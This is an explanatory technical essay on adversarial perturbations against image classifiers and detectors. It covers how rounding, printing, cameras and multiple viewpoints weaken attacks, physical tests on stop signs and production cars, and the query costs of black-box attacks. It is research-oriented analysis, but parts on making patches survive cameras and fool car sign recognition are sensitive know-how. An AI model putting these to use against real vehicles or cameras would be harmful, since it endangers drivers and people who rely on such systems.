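Suppose a perturbation points in the optimal direction and has a length of 1.02ρ. It still succeeds if it loses 1% of its length, which leaves 1.01ρ, but if it loses 5%, only 0.97ρ remains and the classifier gives the correct answer again. In general, a perturbation of length kρ can lose up to a fraction 1 − 1/k of its length, so one of length 3ρ can lose up to two thirds.

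If a perturbation points in the wrong direction, how much it can shrink depends on the distance to the boundary along that direction. At 60 degrees from the optimal direction, a flat boundary is 2ρ away, so a perturbation of length 3ρ can lose only a third of its length. A high magnitude ratio therefore doesn't guarantee that a perturbation has much room to shrink. DeepFool's perturbations on ResNet-50 were more than three times the minimum length, but they were not in the optimal direction and ended just past the boundary, so shrinking them even slightly would bring them back across it.

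How much a perturbation can shrink and still change the model's answer depends on what the attack optimises. A minimum-norm attack searches for the smallest perturbation that works, so it leaves almost no room to shrink. PGD keeps raising the loss after the answer has changed, so its perturbation can shrink a lot whenever its budget is well above the distance to the decision boundary.

Basile, Karantzas and colleagues (2023), in *Frequency maps reveal the correlation between Adversarial Attacks and Implicit Bias*, provide some indirect evidence of this difference. They attacked a CIFAR-10 network, ResNet-20, with PGD at 8/255 and with two minimum-norm attacks, DeepFool and Fast Minimum Norm (FMN). They then passed the attacked images through filters that weaken some spatial frequencies. Filters trained on FMN images restored accuracy to 78% on FMN images and 77% on DeepFool images, but only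 43% on PGD images. Even filters trained on PGD images restored accuracy to only 54% on PGD images. The attacks may also use different frequencies, so the reserve may not explain the whole gap.

### Overshoot and confidence

DeepFool's final overshoot, for instance by a factor of 1.02, covers a loss of just under 2%.

The Carlini-Wagner attack has a confidence setting, a margin m by which the wrong class must beat the correct one. The attack's penalty reaches zero only when the wrong class leads by m, so a positive m pushes the image past the boundary. With m = 0, the image ends up at the boundary.

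If the correct class leads by L at the image and this lead shrinks at a constant rate along the perturbation, an attack with margin m stops at a magnitude ratio of 1 + m/L. A margin of 5 gives a ratio of 1.5 for an image with a lead of 10, and 3.5 for an image with a lead of 2. The margin therefore helps most on images that start close to the boundary, whereas DeepFool's factor lengthens every perturbation by the same percentage. This difference matters for disturbances of a fixed absolute size, such as rounding, because they do the most damage to short perturbations.

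### Rounding to whole brightness levels

When software saves an image, rounding erases any change smaller than half a brightness level (0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1) and turns a change of 0.6 levels into a full level.

*Walking on the Edge* (Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues, 2019) models the effect of rounding on a perturbation with a random direction, whose entries closely follow a bell curve. The table applies this model to a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels, the input size of Inception v3. The third column shows how far the rounded perturbation moves the image in the original direction, as a share of the original perturbation's length.

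| ℓ2 length before rounding | Values that still change | Forward movement left | ℓ2 length after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | practically none | 0% | 0 |
| 0.32 | 0.15% | 3% | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 4% | 41% | 0.42 |
| 1 | 31% | 98% | 1.14 |
| 2 | 61% | 100% | 2.08 |

Rounding does almost no harm to a perturbation of length 1 but severely weakens one of length 0.32, the average length Carlini and Wagner needed on this network. To reach a boundary 0.32 away after rounding, a perturbation must be about 1.8 times that long, so a 2% overshoot makes almost no difference. Longer perturbations keep their movement toward the boundary because the rounding errors are mostly sideways and cancel out. On a handwritten digit with 784 pixels, rounding errors total only about 0.03 in length, so they hardly affect perturbations longer than 1.

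Bu, Duan and colleagues (2019), in *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem*, measured the effect for 20 attack and verification tools at their default settings by counting successes before and after converting the images back to whole levels. These are some of their results on 100 ImageNet images. L-BFGS is the attack Szegedy and colleagues used, and the basic iterative method (BIM) repeats small FGSM steps.

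| Attack | Network | Success before conversion | Success after conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner, ℓ2 | Inception v3 | 100% | 10% |
| DeepFool | ResNet-34 | 100% | 23% |
| L-BFGS | Inception v3 | 100% | 77% |
| BIM | Inception v3 | 100% | 100% |

Bu and colleagues warn against comparing the tools with each other, because the networks differ and some of the attacks were targeted. It is more informative to compare BIM with and without a search offered by the software package Foolbox. The search looks between the original image and the finished adversarial image for the point where the network's answer changes. BIM lost 90% of its successes to rounding with the search on, and none with it off. The search removes BIM's margin beyond that point, but it also replaces changes of whole pixel levels with fractional ones, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

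Carlini and Wagner counted a success only after rounding, and their pixel-by-pixel repair never failed. This may explain why they reported only slight damage, which seems to contradict these results. Bu and colleagues tested the attack with this repair on handwritten digits and found that the repair saved many more examples without lengthening the perturbations. The 10% in the table is the success rate of the attack's default version, which lacks an adequate reserve.

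Raising the confidence setting of the Carlini-Wagner attack also made it succeed more often after conversion, but with a larger perturbation. DeepFool's setting for larger perturbations did not help, probably because the increase was too small. By the calculation above, the increase needed is closer to 80% than to a few per cent.

An attack can also take rounding into account while it runs. Zhang and colleagues tested this with their own minimum-norm attack, which moves along the decision boundary in search of a closer point. With 100 gradient computations per image, it succeeded on every ImageNet image however they handled rounding, but the average length varied:

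- 1.43 when they rounded only at the end
- 0.32 when they rounded after every step, so that later steps could correct the errors
- 0.28 when they also adjusted the length of each step to allow for rounding
- 0.16 without any rounding.

Rounding therefore still made the best version's perturbations three quarters longer on ImageNet. On handwritten digits, the average length rose only from 1.35 to 1.37, as expected from the small rounding error there.

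The way software removes the fraction also matters. Truncation erases small increases and magnifies small decreases. A value raised from 100 to 100.9 returns to 100, while a value lowered from 100 to 99.9 drops to 99. *DMS* (2024) proposes using the loss gradient to choose whether each value is rounded up or down, so that the rounding errors add to the attack instead of cancelling. This can lengthen the perturbation. Moving every value of a 299 by 299 image by one level gives an ℓ2 length of 2.03, more than six times the 0.32 that Carlini and Wagner needed.

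### Success against budget

Researchers often plot an attack's success rate against its budget to show how the attack depends on magnitude. Basile and colleagues ran untargeted PGD against their undefended ResNet-20, which classified 92.3% of clean CIFAR-10 test images correctly.

| ℓ∞ budget | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 1/255 | 68.56% |
| 3/255 | 99.78% |
| 8/255 | 100% |

The attack's success rate rises gradually with the budget because images differ in their boundary distance. For a single image, the attack fails at every budget below that distance and can succeed at every budget above it. If PGD always finds an error when one exists, 68.56% of the images have an ℓ∞ boundary distance of at most 1/255, and another 31.22% have one between 1/255 and 3/255.

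The table does not directly measure the reserve of an 8/255 attack, because PGD computes a new perturbation at each budget. It suggests a large reserve, since the budget is at least eight times the boundary distance for more than two thirds of the images, which would allow a loss of 87.5%. But shrinking the 8/255 perturbation to an eighth of its size does not produce the one PGD found at 1/255, and the shrunken version may fail where the new one succeeds. Rossolini's results also suggest this, since PGD's direction on ResNet-50 became less effective for small steps when the budget doubled. Measuring the reserve of a finished attack would require scaling down that same perturbation until the model's answer changed back.

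Minimum-norm attacks give a similar curve without a preset budget. Zhang and colleagues find the shortest successful perturbation for each image and plot the share of images for which a given length is enough. For attacks that need a budget, they try several and keep the smallest successful perturbation. This curve, too, describes how images differ, and each perturbation behind it may fail if made even slightly smaller.

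### Whether longer is always better

An attack that searches within a larger budget can still choose any perturbation within the smaller one, so its success rate never falls as the budget grows, provided the search is good enough. But scaling up an existing perturbation can make it fail, because the perturbed input may pass through the wrong class's region and out the other side.

If every class score changes at a constant rate along the perturbation, enlarging the perturbation can't undo a successful untargeted attack. Each class's region is then convex, so a straight line that leaves the correct class never returns to it, though it may pass through several wrong classes. Deep networks have more complicated regions, so the line can return. With the spherical boundary discussed earlier, for example, a long enough step goes through the wrong class and out again.

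Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, examined how real networks' class scores change along fixed directions. They averaged the curvature of a class's boundary over many images and took the most curved directions. Along such a direction, the class's score was typically nearly symmetric around some point, and it either kept rising or kept falling with distance from that point. With a direction that favoured "frog", larger steps moved more CIFAR-10 images into the frog class, whether the steps went forwards or backwards. With a flat boundary, by contrast, reversing a successful perturbation always fails.

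These directions are common to many images and are not the optimal direction for any one of them. Jetley and colleagues also ran a more direct test, in which they multiplied DeepFool perturbations by factors of up to 10 and applied them to 2,000 images on AlexNet, an early ImageNet network. At every factor they tried, the network's prediction for each perturbed image differed from its prediction for the clean image. An image could still have returned to its original class at a factor between two of those tested.

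In the same experiment, longer perturbations worked more often after resizing. When the researchers shrank each image from 227 to 200 pixels a side and enlarged it again, the original perturbations changed the prediction on 33% of images. Doubling their length raised this to 77%, and multiplying it by 10 raised it to 98%.

No published measurement appears to show how often stretching an adversarial perturbation restores the correct answer in a modern network. The AlexNet result suggests this is rare up to ten times the length of DeepFool's perturbation, but AlexNet is old and undefended.

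Overshooting is a more practical problem for targeted attacks. Suppose that at a distance s along a perturbation, measured in units of ρ, three classes have these scores:

- correct class: 5 − 2s
- target class: 2 + s
- third class: −4 + 3s.

The target overtakes the correct class at s = 1, and the third class overtakes the target at s = 3. An untargeted attack therefore succeeds at any length above ρ, while the targeted attack succeeds only between ρ and 3ρ. At 2ρ, the targeted perturbation can shrink or grow by up to half. At 2.9ρ, it can shrink by more than half, but growing by 4% makes the attack fail. Directions like the frog direction make this kind of error plausible, since a long step along one tends to end in that direction's own class, even if the attacker was targeting another.

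An attack meant to make a network's output useless, and not just wrong, can also be too strong. Galloway, Golubeva and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Examples as an Input-Fault Tolerance Problem*, attacked networks that read street-view house numbers, recomputing the attack at each strength. They measured how many bits of information the predicted digit gives about the true one. Accuracy fell to zero as the attacks grew stronger. When they aimed each image at every wrong digit in turn, the information first fell to zero and then rose to about 0.2 bits, because the strongest attacks never produced the true digit and so each prediction ruled out one possibility.

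The information recovered completely when the attack assigned each digit one fixed target, such as 2 for every 1. Galloway and colleagues take this to mean that the altered images have become genuine members of the target class. But any attack that always hit its targets would give the same result, even if its changes were invisible, because the wrong answer would then identify the original digit exactly.

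Length also matters if the attack must stay unnoticed. Tripling a perturbation of length 0.32 on a 299 by 299 image changes a typical pixel by about half a brightness level, which nobody would see. On handwritten digits, tripling the average length of 1.37 that Zhang and colleagues found changes a typical pixel by 37 levels. The attacker therefore has less room to lengthen a perturbation unnoticed when the network's boundaries are distant.

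### Measures that cover every budget

An attack's success rate at one budget doesn't show what happens at smaller ones. Guo, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Adversarial Frontier*, propose a measure called adversarial hypervolume, which combines a range of budgets. At each budget, an attack looks for the perturbation that most reduces the correct class's lead in probability over the most probable other class, with a negative lead counted as zero. The hypervolume is the area under the curve of this lead against the budget, with the budget axis rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A network that stayed fully confident and correct at every budget would score 1.

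Guo and colleagues attack at ten evenly spaced budgets, using a 20-step method related to PGD. They use the lead at the end of each interval for the whole interval, which slightly underestimates the area because the curve falls. Doubling the number of intervals roughly halves the error, as long as the lead has no sudden jumps.

On CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ budgets up to 8/255, an undefended WideResNet scored 0.06. Ranking defended networks by score can give a different order from ranking them by accuracy. One adversarially trained WideResNet kept 72% accuracy at the full budget and scored 0.43, while a ResNet-18 trained with the researchers' own method kept 55% and scored 0.46. When the researchers left synthetic images out of the ResNet-18's training, its accuracy under attack fell to 41% but its score rose to 0.56. They suspect that the network had become over-confident, and recommend reporting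 both measures.

The hypervolume can change when tolerance does not, which is a serious weakness if the aim is to measure tolerance. Doubling all of a network's raw class scores, before it converts them to probabilities, leaves every decision boundary where it was, so no perturbation needs to be longer or more accurate. But the probabilities become more extreme, and the hypervolume rises.

The area under the plain accuracy curve avoids this problem because it depends only on where the boundaries are. For images that the network classifies correctly without an attack, the area equals the average boundary distance, with any distance above the largest budget counted as that budget. For ResNet-20, the three success rates show that the mean ℓ∞ boundary distance is at most 1.64 brightness levels, about a fifth of the usual budget of 8. The mean would reach 1.64 only if every image's distance were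 at the top of its possible range.

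## What printing, cameras and preprocessing do to a perturbation

If an attacker prints a pattern and someone else's camera photographs it, the ink, the lens and the camera's software change its strength and shape, so the classifier receives a different perturbation from the one the attacker computed.

### A gain and a residual

Compare the picture that reaches the classifier with the noise-free picture that the same camera would have taken of the unaltered object, from the same place and in the same light. The difference between them is

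received perturbation = aδ + e.

Here δ is the perturbation the attacker designed, moved to where the object appears in the picture. The gain a is the share of δ that survives, and the residual e is the rest of the difference, which is at right angles to δ.

The gain changes only the length. The residual changes the direction and adds length. If δ has length r, the cosine of the angle between the designed and received perturbations is ar/√(a²r² + |e|²). With a flat boundary, the attack succeeds if

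a · r cos θ + (the component of e towards the boundary) ≥ ρ,

where θ is the direction error of δ. The boundary distance ρ is now that of the unaltered object's picture, which can differ from that of the file the attacker worked on.

Suppose ρ is 1 for a 224 by 224 colour image, and the attacker's perturbation has length 3 and a direction error of 60 degrees.

| On the way to the classifier | Gain | Length of residual | Length received | Direction error received | Movement towards the boundary |
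|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 | 0 | 3 | 60° | 1.5 |
| Weakening only | 0.6 | 0 | 1.8 | 60° | 0.9 (fails) |
| Weakening and random noise | 0.8 | 6 | 6.5 | 79° | 1.2 |
| Weakening and the worst consistent error | 0.8 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 72° | 0.77 (fails) |

The random noise turns the perturbation further than the consistent error does, but the attack still works. In 150,528 dimensions, noise of length 6 typically moves the image only about 0.015 towards or away from the boundary. The consistent error is a twelfth as long but reduces the perturbation's progress towards the boundary by 0.43. The angle by which a camera turns a perturbation is therefore a poor guide to whether the attack will work, unless we also know whether the error is random.

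### From the printer to the classifier

Printers can't reproduce every colour that a screen can, so they use the nearest one they can. This weakens the perturbation where it relies on strong colours and changes its direction in the same way on every print. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) compared three digital patches with their printed versions and found that 99.34% of the pixels differed on average. That figure counts even the smallest difference, so it doesn't measure how much printing changed the perturbation's size. *TRAP* (2026) reports that a patch optimised only on a computer generally loses its effect once printed.

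Using only printable colours from the start may weaken an attack only slightly. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026), a study of decals seen from almost directly above, measured the colours its printer could produce. Decals made with a more colourful palette of the same number of colours were no more effective. The attack's rate was 0.121 in simulation, and physical tests gave an upper bound of 0.133, but there were too few physical tests to show whether printing made a difference.

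Distance mainly weakens a perturbation, and it weakens fine patterns most. At three times the distance, each camera pixel averages the area that nine pixels covered before. A patch of uniform colour keeps its full strength, a pattern of random signs keeps about a third, and a fine checkerboard keeps about a ninth. A change in viewing angle mainly changes the perturbation's direction in pixel space, because it skews the pattern and moves values into neighbouring pixels.

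Changes in lighting do much less harm. Extra brightness adds the same amount to the perturbed and original pictures, so δ doesn't change unless some pixels reach their maximum value. Lower contrast shrinks δ, but it also shrinks the differences within the picture. For a linear classifier with no constant term, the distance to the boundary shrinks by the same factor as δ, so the magnitude ratio stays the same.

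Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, tested whether changing an image's brightness or contrast undoes the effect of a perturbation. They used 1,000 ImageNet images, the network Inception v3 and perturbations of at most 16 brightness levels per pixel. Changing brightness or contrast restored the correct answer on fewer than 5% of the images altered by FGSM and the basic iterative method, and on under 20% of those altered by an iterative attack aimed at the least likely class.

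Sensor noise is a random residual. If its standard deviation is one brightness level, it typically moves an image only 0.004 towards or away from a flat boundary, so a small overshoot is enough to compensate for it.

Resizing averages or blends neighbouring pixels, so it affects a perturbation much as distance does. In Jetley and colleagues' test, doubling the length of the perturbations more than doubled the share that survived resizing, as expected if resizing mainly weakens them. JPEG compression splits an image into small blocks, describes each block as a sum of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern, usually in larger steps for the finer ones. This rounding erases some of the perturbation and changes the direction of what is left.

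In Kurakin and colleagues' tests, blur, noise and JPEG compression undid more adversarial perturbations than changes in brightness and contrast did. They restored the correct answer on up to 80–90% of the images altered by iterative attacks, but none removed every adversarial example. The effect of noise is surprising. Unless the noise was very strong, the iterative perturbations probably ended in thin parts of the wrong region, where the flat-boundary rule doesn't hold.

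Cameras also differ in how their software turns sensor readings into a picture. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) cites earlier work in which these differences strongly affected how reliably an attack worked.

### Photographs of printed images

Kurakin and colleagues also ran the first test of the whole path. They printed clean and adversarial ImageNet images on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone, and cropped the pictures automatically. They didn't control the lighting or distance carefully, but they pointed the camera roughly straight at the page. They didn't adjust the attacks for printing or photography.

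To measure the damage, they defined the destruction rate as the share of images that the network gets right again after the transformation, out of those it classifies correctly when clean and wrongly when perturbed. Each experiment started from 102 images, either chosen at random or selected because the network was right about the clean version and confidently wrong about the adversarial one.

| Budget, in brightness levels | FGSM, random images | FGSM, selected images | Basic iterative, random | Basic iterative, selected | Least likely class, random | Least likely class, selected |
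|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 12.5% | 5.1% | 40.4% | 60.0% | 72.2% | 87.5% |
| 8 | 33.3% | 14.6% | 52.1% | 64.7% | 86.3% | 88.9% |
| 4 | 46.7% | 32.4% | 52.4% | 77.5% | 90.3% | 91.9% |
| 2 | 61.1% | 49.5% | 71.7% | 80.8% | 82.1% | 93.1% |

Photographing the images reversed the ranking of the attacks. At a budget of 16, the iterative least-likely-class attack left the network 1% accurate on randomly chosen images in digital form, but 60% accurate on the photographs. FGSM left it about 36% accurate on both. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative attacks rely on subtler patterns, which the camera destroys more easily.

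High confidence in the wrong answer protected FGSM images, but images from the iterative attacks did worse when selected for high confidence. A confidence margin helps when the perturbation is weakened, but it may be of little use if the camera also changes the perturbation's direction.

These rates are rough. The 12.5% comes from about 50 images, because the others were already misclassified or never fooled the network. The destruction rate also counts a perturbation as surviving when photographing the image would have caused a mistake anyway. For the selected images with FGSM at a budget of 2, about half of the adversarial photographs were still misclassified, but so were 11% of the clean ones.

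### The dispute over moving cameras

A moving car sees a stop sign from many positions. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that this largely removes the danger of adversarial examples. They used FGSM, with budgets of up to 51 brightness levels, to attack a traffic-sign classifier and YOLO, a detector that finds and labels objects in a scene. They then photographed the printed signs from two distances and calculated destruction rates.

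| Attack | Detector, 0.5 m | Detector, 1.5 m | Classifier, 0.5 m | Classifier, 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 78% | 82% | 70% | 22% |
| Iterative FGSM | 32% | 86% | 60% | 67% |
| L-BFGS | 51% | 93% | 90% | 100% |

The iterative attack on the detector worked fairly well up close but hardly at all from three times as far away. FGSM on the classifier did better from further away, which Lu and colleagues attributed to its coarser pattern. They concluded that a perturbation works best at one particular distance and weakens at others.

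The samples were small. At 1.5 metres the detector found only 28% of the unaltered signs. The percentages in the table are consistent with counting only the signs that were recognised when unaltered, which numbered 65 and 28 at the two distances for the detector, and 20 and 9 for the classifier. If they were calculated this way, the 22% is two signs out of nine.

In a further test, they attached the printed signs to a real stop sign and drove a car towards it. The detector rarely misread them. It classified one altered sign as a sports ball in two frames and as a stop sign in the rest, so a car that took a majority vote over many frames would recognise the sign. They wrote that adversarial examples might be "a curiosity with little practical impact" if no one could build a perturbation that works from most viewpoints, but they left open whether anyone could.

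Standard attacks fail when the viewpoint changes, but *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) showed that attacks can be designed to keep working. Its method, expectation over transformation, looks for one perturbation that succeeds on average over a range of simulated viewing conditions. For flat images, the range covered rotation by up to 22.5 degrees, rescaling, shifts, brightness changes and noise. In a test on 1,000 ImageNet images, Inception v3 classified 96.4% of the transformed versions as the attacker's chosen class.

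They then 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball and took 100 photographs of each from many viewpoints. Inception v3 classified the turtle as a rifle in 82% of its photographs and correctly in 2%, and the baseball as an espresso in 59% and correctly in 10%. The printed colours were noticeably wrong and varied between prints, but the simulated conditions had allowed for large colour errors.

Athalye and colleagues answered the question that Lu and colleagues had left open, at least for classifiers. They tested two small objects on a single network whose gradients they could use, so their work didn't show that a detector in a moving car would fail.

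### What tolerance to many views costs

The flat-boundary rule shows why this kind of optimisation helps. For each view, changing the attacker's pattern in one particular direction moves the resulting picture towards the boundary most efficiently. Suppose every view needs the same movement ρ along its own direction, and the cosine between any two of these directions is c.

A perturbation designed for a single view moves the picture in every other view by only c times its length. It needs a length of ρ/c to succeed in all of them. The shortest perturbation that succeeds in n views combines all n directions equally, and its length is

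ρ √(n / (1 + (n − 1)c)).

| Number of views | c = 0 | c = 0.1 | c = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1ρ | 1ρ | 1ρ |
| 10 | 3.2ρ | 2.3ρ | 1.8ρ |
| 100 | 10ρ | 3.0ρ | 2.0ρ |
| No limit | no finite length | 3.2ρ | 2ρ |
| Attack designed for one view, to succeed in all | impossible | 10ρ | 4ρ |

With a cosine of 0.1, an attack optimised over all views needs about 3 times the boundary distance, compared with 10 times for one designed for a single view. Once the perturbation covers many views, adding similar ones barely increases the length it needs. If the views have nothing in common, the required length grows without limit as views are added. Athalye and colleagues give the extreme example of a transformation that replaces every pixel with a random value, which erases any perturbation.

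Athalye and colleagues found that a perturbation generally has to be larger, and so more visible, to work under a wider range of conditions. One that only has to tolerate rotation can be smaller than one that has to tolerate rotation, shifts and rescaling together. The average change per pixel, measured in a colour space designed to match human perception, was about 100 times larger for their simulated 3D objects than for their flat images, although the two aren't strictly comparable. They expected that a more accurate printer would have allowed smaller changes.

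The parts of a pattern that survive at every distance tend to be coarse, which makes them easier for people to see. *Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025) notes that physical attacks are often more conspicuous than digital ones because they must work under changing light, pose and distance.

### Stickers on a stop sign

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) used both real photographs and simulated changes to cover the range of conditions. They put black and white stickers on a real stop sign to try to make a classifier label it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. They had full access to the classifier, which they had trained to recognise 17 kinds of American sign.

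The stickers succeeded at all 15 combinations of distance and angle, from 5 to 40 feet and up to 60 degrees. They also succeeded in 84.8% of the sampled frames filmed from a car moving at up to 20 mph. A second design that resembled graffiti succeeded at 10 of the 15 positions, and all five failures were within 10 feet of the sign. On a second classifier, the success rates were 80% at fixed positions and 87.5% from the car.

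Some of these successes were narrow. At 5 feet and 45 degrees, the classifier gave the speed limit a probability of 0.37 and the stop sign 0.31.

The researchers also cropped each picture by hand to line the sign up with the images used to design the attack. When they cropped somewhat randomly instead, the first classifier gave the chosen speed-limit answer 70% of the time, down from 100%, but it still gave some wrong answer 90% of the time. Small errors in position therefore reduced the rate of the chosen answer much more than the overall rate of mistakes.

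A classifier given a neatly cropped sign is also easier to fool than a detector, which has to find the sign first. According to *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), Lu and colleagues replied with a second paper showing that these stickers did not fool leading detectors. In December 2017, *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry) presented physical objects that fooled two standard detectors, but the perturbations had to be large.

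### Tests on production cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested printed attacks on four car models from 2023 and 2024, all from best-selling brands in the United States. They used three published attacks that hide a sign from a detector, including a later version of Eykholt and colleagues' method. They had no access to the cars' software, so they designed each attack using two public detectors and hoped it would also work on the cars.

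Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed-limit signs, including one that recognised both. This gave 30 combinations of attack, public detector, car and sign. The researchers drove past each altered sign three times on a rooftop car park, at 5 mph in sunshine.

In 28 of the 30 combinations, the attack never worked. In the other two, both against the same car's stop-sign recognition, it worked on all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers, where the attacks were transferred between academic models. The original rate wasn't always an overestimate, since one of the attacks that worked every time on this car had a reported rate of only 18.9%.

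Part of the gap comes from what counts as a success. Academic studies usually report the share of video frames in which the attack works. But three of the four cars remembered a sign after seeing it for one second, and kept it in memory for at least a minute, until they had driven past. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work during every period in which the car could detect it. If the attack succeeds in each of m periods with probability x, independently, it hides the sign with probability

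x^m.

At x = 0.8 and m = 5, this is 33%. An attack that makes a car see a sign that isn't there has to succeed only once. The probability of at least one success is 1 − (1 − x)^m, or 99.97% for the same values.

Wang and colleagues applied a version of this calculation to attacks on academic detectors with full access to the model.

| Attack | Average success per frame | Lowest success in any distance range | Estimated success against a car with memory |
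|---|---|---|---|
| Later version of Eykholt and colleagues' method | 56.8% | 10.0% | 6.6% |
| Second attack | 87.1% | 56.6% | 45.1% |
| Third attack | 47.5% | 3.1% | 5.2% |

An attack that works at most distances can therefore still fail the test if it fails at one. This is stricter than the majority vote that Lu and colleagues had in mind. The estimates may be somewhat too low, because the formula ignores that success at one distance probably makes success at the next more likely.

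Memory can't explain the whole result. The car that two attacks fooled had memory, while all six attacks on stop-sign recognition failed on the only car without it. Those failures must have another cause, most likely that the car's software differs too much from the public detectors.

The slow driving may also have made the attacks look weaker than they would be on a road. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph, but under 4 seconds at 30 mph. If an attack has a 90% chance of hiding the sign in each second, the formula gives it about a 10% chance of hiding the sign for the whole 50 metres at 5 mph, and 67% at 30 mph.

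The cars were tested only with attacks that hide signs. The researchers also transferred one attack to six academic detectors and estimated its success rate against a system with memory at 12.4% for hiding a sign and 64.2% for creating a false one. A low success rate for hiding attacks therefore doesn't show that the cars would resist false signs.

### Other systems

Even when an attack causes a car to miss an object in most frames, the rest of the driving system may compensate, though it doesn't always. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks with misdetection rates above 70% could still have no effect on a complete system with tracking, planning and control. It also cites a study in which patches on the road made a car with automated lane centring leave its lane before a driver could react.

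Success rates on research platforms can be much higher than on production cars. *Beyond Crash* (2026) displayed a sequence of patches on a phone screen in front of a test vehicle programmed to drive straight. In both test environments, the vehicle steered as the patches directed throughout the sequence. The researchers had designed the patches to tolerate changes in brightness, contrast, scale and blur, and using a phone screen avoided printing errors.

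A patch shown on a phone screen has also stopped a deployed face-recognition camera from recognising authorised users, in a live demonstration by Leonenkova and Shumitskaya (2026, *From Pixels to Reality*). The demonstration shows that such an attack is possible, but not how often it works with different people, cameras and lighting.

*Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) similarly criticizes physical tests in general, which often present isolated successes and use measures that don't allow a fair comparison. *AdvScene* (2026) proposes testing one fixed patch in a digital reconstruction of a real scene while varying the camera's path, the distance and the target's position. This would show the distances and angles at which a patch stops working, which can't be seen from an average success rate. The result would still depend on how closely the simulated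 camera matches the real one.

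## What accuracy costs an attacker without access to the model

An attacker who can't read a model's gradients can estimate them by submitting inputs and reading the outputs. Each query gives a little information about the right direction, so an attack that tolerates more error in direction needs fewer queries.

### From an angle to a number of queries

An attacker who can read the loss for each input can measure its slope in any direction. Measuring the slope separately for each of Inception v3's 268,203 input values takes 268,204 queries, one per value plus one for the unchanged image. *A note on hyperparameters in black-box adversarial examples* (2018) gives a figure of 2D queries, where D is the number of input values, because it counts one query on each side of the image for each value. The second query for each value cancels most of the error that the loss's curvature causes.

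With only k random directions, the attacker learns just the part of the gradient that lies in the subspace they span. As in the earlier result for random subspaces, the cosine between that part and the whole gradient is about √(k/D). A flat boundary requires a cosine of at least ρ/r. Setting the two equal gives the number of measurements for one successful step:

k ≈ D(ρ/r)².

| Magnitude ratio r/ρ | Cosine needed | CIFAR-10 (D = 3,072) | 224 by 224 colour image (D = 150,528) | Inception v3 (D = 268,203) |
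|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 770 | 38,000 | 67,000 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 120 | 6,000 | 11,000 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 31 | 1,500 | 2,700 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 8 | 380 | 670 |

When the perturbation is 10 times as long as the distance to the boundary, an attack on Inception v3 needs about 2,700 measurements, 1% of the number needed for the full gradient. The attack needs a quarter as many measurements if the perturbation is twice as long, and four times as many if the boundary is twice as far away.

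In practice, attacks often just multiply each random direction by its measured slope and average the results, as the widely used natural evolution strategies (NES) method does. *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior* (Cheng, Dong and colleagues, 2019) gives a formula by which such an average has a squared cosine of k/(D + k − 1), compared with k/D for solving the equations exactly. The difference is about 1% at 2,700 measurements and becomes large only when k approaches D. At that point averaging gives a cosine of 0.71, while solving the equations exactly would recover the whole gradient.

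Ilyas and colleagues prove that when an attacker knows only the measurements, no estimate of the gradient has less error than least squares, which picks the smallest gradient consistent with them. They also show that NES is nearly equivalent to least squares when k is small. Choosing the random directions more cleverly therefore can't help much, and an attacker has to know something about the gradient in advance to do better.

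### How the estimate compares with real attacks

Ilyas and colleagues attacked Inception v3 with a limit of 10,000 queries per image. They compared NES with their own method, which uses prior knowledge about gradients.

| Attack | Norm | Average queries | Failure rate | Average queries on images that NES fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | ℓ∞ | 1,735 | 22.2% | 1,735 |
| Own method, one prior | ℓ∞ | 1,781 | 11.6% | 1,214 |
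| Own method, two priors | ℓ∞ | 1,117 | 4.6% | 703 |
| NES | ℓ2 | 2,938 | 34.4% | 2,938 |
| Own method, one prior | ℓ2 | 2,690 | 30.4% | 2,421 |
| Own method, two priors | ℓ2 | 1,858 | 15.5% | 999 |

The averages cover only successful attacks, so a method that also succeeds on harder images can look less efficient than it is. The last column removes this effect.

The flat formula predicts the NES figures fairly well. FGSM needed an average ℓ∞ size of 0.004 on this network in Carlini and Wagner's tests. With a budget of 0.05 the magnitude ratio is 12.5, which calls for about 1,700 directions. NES uses two queries per direction, so the prediction is 3,400 queries, twice the measured average. For ℓ2, a budget of 5 and Carlini and Wagner's average length of 0.32 give 2,200 queries, against 2,938 measured. (These are the budgets that Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly used on the same network, and the comparison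 assumes that Ilyas and colleagues used them too.)

Some of this agreement is luck, because the formula describes a single step, while NES takes many steps with fewer measurements each. If the gradient never changed, ten steps with 270 measurements each would add up to a perturbation with the same cosine as one step with 2,700, because their independent errors partly cancel. Taking many steps lets the attack stop as soon as the answer changes, which saves queries on easy images. But if the loss is strongly curved, the gradient turns between steps and old measurements become less useful.

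The formula can also explain the failures. With 10,000 queries, NES can measure 5,000 directions and reach a cosine of 0.14, which is enough only if the boundary is closer than about a seventh of the budget, or 0.007 here. That is less than twice FGSM's average, so the boundary could easily be farther away for a fifth of the images.
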